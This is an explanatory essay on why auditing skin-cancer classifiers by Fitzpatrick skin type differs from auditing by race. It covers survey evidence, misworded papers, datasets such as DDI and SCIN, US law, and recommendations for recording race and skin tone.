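Doctors can usually see the patient when they assign a type, and this seems to affect the type they choose. Chan, Ehrlich and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the role of race in quantitative measures of skin pigmentation*, compared the self-reported race of 558 people with several measures of their skin. Race correlated at 0.55 with the type a physician assigned but only 0.28 with the type people gave themselves. Squaring these correlations shows that race accounts for about 30% of the variation in the physicians' types and 8% in the self-reported ones. Ware and colleagues report a similar contrast but cite a survey by He and colleagues that involved no physicians.

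Only 76 of the 558 participants were not White, which probably lowers all the correlations. This imbalance can't easily explain the gap between 0.55 and 0.28, since both figures come from the same participants.

The physicians' types probably correlated more strongly with race than the patients' own answers did because they reflected something besides skin colour, such as the patient's hair, face or recorded race. Better judgment of colour is a less likely explanation, because instrument readings, which measure colour directly, also correlated less strongly with race (below 0.40) than the physicians' types did. He and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors mostly put patients who were not White into types IV to VI because of their colour or ethnic background. An auditor may therefore learn more about race from a type in a doctor's notes than from one based on the patient's own answers,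 but only because the doctor took race into account.

### How much of the link comes from the definitions

Part of the correlation between type VI and being Black exists because doctors put patients in type VI for being Black, so that part is not evidence that skin type measures race. Del Bino and colleagues note that types V and VI are based on colour or ethnic origin. According to StatPearls' *Laser Fitzpatrick Skin Type Recommendations* (2023), the original intention was to put all Black people in type VI. But people who identify as Black report types from IV to VI, and in the larger survey each type was reported by some of them.

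The two large tables help show how much the wording matters. Sommers and colleagues described type VI as "dark brown or black, never burns", while the survey by He and colleagues described it only as never burning and tanning profusely.

| | Description mentions colour (Sommers and colleagues) | Description mentions only burning and tanning (He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants who chose type VI | 72% | 48% |
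| White participants who chose type V or VI | 1.5% | 18% |

Without the colour words, Fitzpatrick type separates Black and White participants much less sharply. The comparison is rough, because the studies recruited different people and He and colleagues asked about only half an hour of sun. But it suggests that a good part of the clear pattern in Philadelphia and San Juan came from women matching themselves to a colour word, which for some was also the name of their race.

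The rest of the link between race and Fitzpatrick type has a physical basis, because more melanin protects the skin from sunburn. In the larger survey, nearly half the Black participants said they never burn, without being prompted about skin colour.

He and colleagues also tested whether race helps predict skin type once a person's appearance is known. Their statistical model, which used age, sex, and hair, eye and skin colour, was off by 0.93 types on average. Adding race reduced the error to 0.92. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as predicting type to within one point "with 92% accuracy", but 0.92 is the average error.

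Race still predicted reported skin type after the model adjusted for appearance, with Black participants having about 3.6 times the odds of White participants of reporting a higher type. He et al. suggest that this reflects unmeasured genetic differences, such as how quickly melanin moves towards the skin's surface after sun exposure. A simpler explanation is that they measured skin colour crudely. Participants matched the inside of their wrist to one of four shades, and 78% chose one of the two lightest. People who picked the same shade could have quite different skin colours, and race may have captured some of the differences that the four shades missed.

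### The case for using type as a stand-in for race

Auditors have reasonable grounds for using skin type in place of race. Annotators can assign a type, but not a race, to people in old photographs, and type is clearly related to race. If a classifier misses many cancers on skin of types V and VI, that should worry Black patients, since about four in five of them have those types. Refusing to use the label could leave racial gaps unexamined. People also often treat others according to how dark their skin looks.

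This is a good argument for doing the audit and telling Black patients the result, but it does not make skin type a measure of race. The most useful figure would be the share of people in the dark-skin group who are Black, which was 82% in one study and 29% in another. Auditors with anonymous photographs don't know the patients' racial mix, so they can't tell which figure is closer to the share in their own data.

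A photograph of a mole also leaves out most of what people use to recognise race. Lu and colleagues cite a U.S. health survey that compared people's self-reported race with the race others perceived. The two agreed for 98% of White and 96% of Black participants, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Even people who can see someone's face and hair, or hear them speak, often get some groups wrong. An annotator looking at a few centimetres of forearm sees only skin colour, so the label cannot contain more information about race than the colour does.

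An auditor can report a performance gap between types I–II and V–VI without treating skin type as a substitute for race. The gap is a result about skin type, or about skin tone if the types came from photographs. Replacing "type VI" with "Black" in the report adds a claim about race without adding any evidence.

Fitzpatrick did not think of his scale as racial. Ware and colleagues report that in his 1988 article he called race and ethnicity cultural and political terms with no scientific basis. According to StatPearls, the words white, brown and black in his table described complexion, not the ethnic group a person identifies with. This view is hard to reconcile with a type intended for all Black people. Fitzpatrick may have assumed that Black people's skin was similar enough to share one type, but the surveys show that it is not.

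In *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color and Race*, a 2026 commentary in the dermatology journal *Cutis*, Kanika Garg and Amy McMichael argue that doctors and researchers use Fitzpatrick type as a proxy for race because it is easy and familiar and because no alternative has become standard. They say the main harm is that this hides differences within types IV to VI, which include people with very different skin and backgrounds. Researchers who use these types to represent race may misclassify participants and miss differences in how well a treatment works. The commentary presents no new data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

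Garg and McMichael suggest recording patients' self-identified race and ethnicity alongside type, with a more detailed description of their skin colour. *Considerations for Physicians Treating Skin of Color*, a review for doctors, also recommends considering all three, because skin type helps a doctor assess the skin while a patient's ethnic background may help explain their beliefs and habits around health. A clinic collecting new images can record this information by asking a few extra questions, but that doesn't help with the anonymous photographs already in public archives.

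## What goes wrong when an audit by skin type is reported as an audit by race?

Researchers who report an audit by skin type as an audit by race make claims about people they may never have tested. They can also miss racial gaps that arise before anyone takes a photograph.

### Papers that turn skin types into races

Pushkar Aggarwal's 2021 paper, *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, compared a program trained on light skin with one trained on dark skin. Aggarwal calls people of types I to III "Caucasians" and people of types IV and V "individuals of color". The photographs came from four online atlases, one of them Greek, and the paper describes them only by skin type, so readers cannot tell any patient's race. In the survey by He and colleagues, 45% of the people with types I to III were not White, and 22% of those with types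 IV and V were. That survey recruited heavily among minority groups, so the proportions in the atlases are probably different, but readers cannot check them.

The racial wording also makes a weak result sound important. Aggarwal tested each program on 15 melanomas and 15 basal cell carcinomas. The light-skin program recognised 9 melanomas and 8 basal cell carcinomas, and the dark-skin program recognised 8 and 7. Aggarwal concludes from this difference of one photograph per cancer that developers would need more images of dark skin than of light skin to get equal performance. Readers who take "individuals of color" literally may think that cancer is inherently harder for software to recognise in anyone who is not White.

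A more recent example is SkinGPT-R1, the model by Shen and colleagues. The paper's title refers to reasoning "across Diverse Ethnicities", and the caption to a chart of accuracy by Fitzpatrick type describes "robust generalization across distinct ethnic groups". The fairness tests used two collections, Fitzpatrick 17k and DDI. Annotators labelled Fitzpatrick 17k for skin type alone. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that DDI's public files give a diagnosis, whether the lesion is malignant, and one of three skin-type groups, so its researchers could check for bias only by skin type. Neither collection can show how well a model works for any ethnic group.

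Shen and colleagues also used racial labels to train the model. A program sorted the training photographs into 12 shades of skin colour, which they merged into three classes called Caucasian, Asian and African. The model predicts the class of a new photograph and uses the prediction to help choose which two of its eight specialised components process the image. This scheme would probably class a pale Korean woman as "Caucasian", a dark-skinned Tamil man as "African", and a Swede photographed in poor light as "Asian".

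Labelling skin types as races does not change the calculations. If the model does better on dark skin because some components specialise in it, it will do so whatever the class is called. But a clinic in Chennai might take the paper as evidence that the model works for its patients' ethnic group, which nobody has tested.

Even a sound result changes when someone converts it from skin type to race. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of cancers on types I to IV and 50% on types V and VI, and nothing except skin type affects its accuracy. In the survey by He and colleagues, 78% of Black participants and 18% of White participants had type V or VI. If cancer patients had the same mix, the classifier would catch:

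- Black patients: 0.78 × 50% + 0.22 × 80% ≈ 57%
- White patients: 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 80% ≈ 75%

The gap between skin types is 30 points, but the gap between races is 18, or about 24 with the shares from Philadelphia and San Juan (80% and 1.5%). An auditor who wrote that the classifier was 30 points worse for Black patients would be wrong in both cases, and could not calculate the correct gap without knowing the patients' race.

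### The patients behind DDI's types V and VI

DDI is the Stanford collection on which three classifiers ranked lesions less accurately on dark skin than on light skin. Daneshjou and colleagues looked for its dark-skinned patients among people who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, though their first report, on 440 images, mentions only Black patients. They chose the matching light-skinned patients "regardless of race". Because they used race to find patients with dark skin, the images of types V and VI presumably all show patients from the groups they searched.

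DDI had no photographs of Asian patients, according to Stanford University's page for a follow-up dataset, DDI-2, so an audit on DDI leaves out Asian patients with type V or VI skin. In the survey by He and colleagues, more than half of the Asian participants had one of those types, and these participants made up about a fifth of everyone with type V or VI.

How much this matters depends on why classifiers fail. If they fail because they have seen too little dark skin, a result from Black patients should carry over to Indian patients with the same skin tone, photographed in the same way. If their errors also depend on which diseases patients have, the result may not carry over. DDI's dark-skinned patients had far more rare cancers than its light-skinned ones, and a group of South Asian patients might have yet another mix of diseases.

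The main comparison also leaves out many lighter-skinned Black patients. About one in five Black people in the two surveys had types I to IV. In DDI, a Black patient of type III or IV would be in the middle group, which the team did not match, and one of type II could appear only in the light-skinned group. ModelDerm's 12% sensitivity on types V and VI is therefore not its sensitivity for Black patients, which outside researchers cannot calculate because the public files don't separate Black patients from Latino ones. Daneshjou and colleagues describe their results in terms of skin tone, so the mistake would lie with someone who quoted them as results by race.

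According to Stanford, a 2021 review found only 11 studies that had trained programs on datasets with Asian patients. None of the datasets had a breakdown by Fitzpatrick type. Seven of the studies used mostly private collections, and the other four used data mostly from South Korea, described only as "Asian". Results for "Asian skin" from those four are probably a poor guide to how a program would work on dark-skinned South Asians. DDI-2 fills part of this gap with 665 photographs of 550 patients who identified as Asian, with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, a Fitzpatrick type and, where available, a more specific ethnicity.

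### Equal accuracy and unequal detection

Suppose an audit finds that a classifier catches 80% of melanomas on every Fitzpatrick type. A company might then announce that it works equally well for all races. But a classifier can find only the cancers that someone photographs. Suppose doctors or patients photograph 90% of melanomas in one racial group and 60% in another. The share of all melanomas that the classifier finds is:

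- first group: 0.90 × 80% = 72%
- second group: 0.60 × 80% = 48%

| Out of 1,000 melanomas | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Never photographed | 100 | 400 |
| Photographed, but missed by the classifier | 180 | 120 |
| Found | 720 | 480 |

The classifier itself misses fewer melanomas in the second group because fewer of them are photographed. A perfect classifier would still find only 60% of that group's melanomas, so improving the software could not bring the group up to 72%. Photographing 90% of the group's melanomas would close the gap without changing the software.

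Patients can also drop out after the classifier has flagged a lesion. If 95% of flagged patients in the first group and 80% in the second get a biopsy, the share diagnosed falls to 68% in the first group and 38% in the second. An audit by skin type tests only one of these steps.

The percentages are invented, and cancers that nobody photographed are hard to count. But doctors do tend to find skin cancers later in people of colour. Some researchers partly blame textbooks with few pictures of dark skin, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Shows Dermatology Educational Materials Often Lack Darker Skin Tones*. *Human Skin Pigmentation* suggests that doctors and patients underestimate the risk of cancer in dark skin. According to Stanford's page for DDI-2, patients of colour also face more barriers to seeing a dermatologist.

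These sources support the direction of the example but not its size. They also use the terms "people of color" and "skin of color", which mix race with skin tone. A skin type label cannot separate causes of delay that depend mainly on tone, such as unfamiliarity with how disease looks on dark skin, from causes that may depend more on race or income, such as lack of insurance or a doctor who doesn't take a complaint seriously.

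A melanoma's location can create a similar problem, since melanomas in dark-skinned people are often on sites such as the sole of the foot. Daneshjou and colleagues grouped these melanomas with all others, and DDI's public files don't give the body site, so an auditor using DDI cannot check whether a program misses melanomas on the sole. A program could catch 80% of melanomas in a test set made up mostly of arms and backs and do much worse on melanomas of the foot.

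Letting people send photographs from home may not equalise access either. Google collected images for the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) dataset by showing advertisements to adults in the United States who were searching for skin problems on their phones, inviting them to contribute pictures (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*). Fewer than 1 in 100 people who saw an advertisement contributed. Asian, Hispanic and African American people were underrepresented compared with the census, though SCIN and the census asked about race differently. If people used a diagnostic app in the same pattern, it could be equally accurate for everyone and still help some groups less.

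### Using race in place of skin tone

Studies of pulse oximeters have often made the opposite mistake, auditing by race and reporting the result as a finding about skin tone. Hao, Matos and colleagues (2026), in *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial*, point out that studies using self-reported race as a proxy cannot account for differences in skin tone within a racial group, so they collected skin tone data alongside hospital records.

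Suppose a skin-cancer classifier catches 85% of cancers on medium brown skin and 55% on very dark skin, and the Black patients with cancer are split evenly between the two skin tones. An audit by race would report 70% for Black patients, which is too low for half of them and too high for the other half. The developers might respond by adding more photographs of Black patients, but if most of the new patients had medium brown skin, the classifier might not improve on very dark skin.

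Tjiu and Lu made a similar substitution when they accepted "Asian" as information about skin type, although Asian people can have any of the six types. *Considerations for Physicians Treating Skin of Color* warns against conflating race with skin type.

Skin tone cannot replace race either. *Skin color reporting in basal cell carcinoma-related randomized controlled trials* notes that Fitzpatrick type tracks skin-cancer risk among White people but did not in studies from Thailand, Korea and Colombia. It argues that an African American and an Asian person with the same brown skin may differ greatly in genes that affect their risk, so trials may need to record both race and colour. That argument is really about genetic ancestry, which both racial labels only roughly indicate, but it is a good reason not to assume that people of the same colour have the same risk.

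An audit of differences between racial groups should use data on race. In *Race and ethnicity stratified analysis of an artificial intelligence-based tool*, primary care doctors and nurse practitioners diagnosed skin conditions from case records, with help from an AI program assigned at random. The researchers compared these diagnoses with those of a panel of dermatologists, separately for each racial and ethnic group that patients had reported. They could then see whether the program widened or narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. They would also have needed a measure of skin tone to find out whether the darkest-skinned patients within a group were diagnosed less accurately.

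### Race and colour in US law

US civil-rights law treats race and colour as separate grounds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of either "race" or "color". In *Walker v. Internal Revenue Service* (1989), a federal court in Georgia allowed a light-skinned Black woman to pursue a claim that her darker-skinned Black supervisor had discriminated against her because of her colour. An audit that compared only Black and White employees could not have detected this kind of discrimination.

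Title VII covers employment, so it does not apply to a patient whose cancer a program misses. The main law for patients is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money. It bans discrimination on grounds listed in older laws, including Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lists race, colour and national origin. A regulation under Section 1557, 45 C.F.R. § 92.210, forbids discrimination on these and other grounds through tools that support decisions about patients. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race or colour as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) includes this regulation among the rules that may apply to fairness in medical AI.

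An auditor doesn't need to report skin tone as race to make a finding legally relevant, because a gap between light and dark skin is evidence about colour, which the law protects in its own right. A measurement of skin colour is better evidence than Fitzpatrick type, which can differ between people with the same shade of skin. An auditor who wants evidence about race needs data on patients' race.

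The regulation may also affect one proposed remedy for unequal accuracy, which is to set a different threshold for each skin type. A program that does this probably uses an input that measures colour, so a hospital might have to identify the program and examine the risk, even though the program is meant to make care more equal. Whether unintended differences in error rates are unlawful is contested, and an audit cannot settle it.

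### Datasets that record race and skin separately

SCIN is a dataset of 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions that includes information patients reported about themselves. Contributors could select one or more racial or ethnic groups and say how their skin reacts to the sun, choosing from six descriptions that mention only burning and tanning. Dermatologists then estimated a Fitzpatrick type from the photographs, and two trained annotators, one in the United States and one in India, estimated a Monk shade. Ward and colleagues found that the dermatologists' estimates differed from the contributors' own reports of skin type for many images. The two annotators also distributed the same photographs differently across the Monk shades.

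SCIN has no instrument readings, and only about half of the contributors gave their race. Fewer than 5% of the contributions show growths, benign or malignant, and dermatologists diagnosed them from photographs without a biopsy. Fewer than 1.5% of contributors, at most about 75 people, are in the three darkest Monk shades. The dataset is useful for studying how labels for race, type and tone relate to one another, but not for testing how well a program finds cancer.

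The ISIC Archive's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*, from the study by Weir and colleagues, has 4,879 dermoscopic images and better measurements of skin, including colorimeter readings. But its lesions are all presumed benign, so auditors can't use it to test whether a program misses cancers.

| Dataset | Race or ethnicity | Fitzpatrick type | Skin tone | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | Used to find patients, but not in the public files | From clinic notes, in three groups | None | Biopsy |
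| DDI-2 | All Asian, some with a specific ethnicity | Recorded for patients | None | Biopsy |
| SCIN | Self-identified, for about half | Self-reported and estimated | Monk shades from photographs | Dermatologists' opinions from photographs |
| MSKCC | Asked in the study | Assigned in person | Monk, Pantone and colorimeter | Presumed benign |

None of the four combines biopsy-proven cancers, measured skin tone and self-identified race for a mixed group of patients. An audit that aims to report on both race and colour needs all three.

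### What to record

A clinic that collects new images could record the following for each patient:

- skin tone on normal skin near the lesion and on the inner upper arm, measured with a colorimeter whose model the researchers name, or matched to a shade chart by a rater under standard lighting
- race and ethnicity as the patient reports them, with the list of options the patient saw
- Fitzpatrick type only if the study concerns the skin's response to ultraviolet light, which is the use that Garg and McMichael recommend in their *Cutis* commentary, with the wording of the questions
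- the body site, and the stage of any cancer
- how the patient came to have the lesion photographed

Hospital records are often wrong about race, so *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, 2025) recommends asking patients directly and training the staff who ask.

Existing reporting guidelines cover some of this. TRIPOD+AI covers studies of prediction models, and STANDING Together covers the documentation of datasets. Alluhaibi drew on these and two other guidelines to make a ten-item checklist and applied it to 87 publications on fairness in medical AI, which scored an average of 4.6 out of 10. The average may be a little unfair because some of the publications were reviews, to which not every item applied. But publications often gave incomplete information about the size of each group, the uncertainty of the results and the source of the demographic labels. Without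 the source, a reader can't tell whether the label "Asian" was a patient's answer or was assigned from a range of pixel colours.

### Analysing race and tone together

Auditors with both labels should use them together. Imagine a classifier tested on 100 cancers in Black patients and 100 in White patients.

| Cancers caught | Lighter skin | Darker skin | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 64 of 100 (64%) |
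| White patients | 76 of 95 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 79 of 100 (79%) |

The gap between the races is 15 points, but there is no gap between Black and White patients with similar skin. The classifier's errors vary with skin tone, so more images of dark skin might help. If it had caught only 12 of the 20 cancers in lighter-skinned Black patients, skin tone would not explain the whole gap. The auditor would then look for other differences, such as later-stage tumours, cancers on different parts of the body or worse cameras at the clinics that Black patients attend.

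The 3 out of 5 is the weak point because its 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 88%. Combining labels quickly produces groups this small. The 852 SCIN contributors who reported an identity other than White would average about 24 people in each combination of six racial groups and six skin types, and perhaps one of the 24 would have a growth. An auditor can avoid dividing patients into so many groups by using measured skin tone as a continuous variable in a statistical model, but the model still needs enough cancers in dark-skinned patients of different races.

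### How to word the result

A claim should name the label, how researchers obtained it and which patients they tested. An accurate sentence for DDI would be "ModelDerm caught 12% of cancers in Black, Hispanic and Latino patients of types V and VI who had biopsies at Stanford's clinics." The shorter "12% in Black patients" would include people the study left out. The caption for SkinGPT-R1 could say, without mentioning ethnic groups, that the model's accuracy on 3,333 atlas photographs was lowest, at 41.4%, for images that annotators had labelled type I.

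When the types come from photographs, "images labelled as types V and VI" is more accurate than "patients with types V and VI", because nobody asked the patients how easily they sunburn. An auditor without data on race can still discuss race, for example by writing that poor results on dark skin are likely to affect many Black and South Asian patients. That is a reasonable inference from surveys of skin type, and the audit report should present it as an inference.
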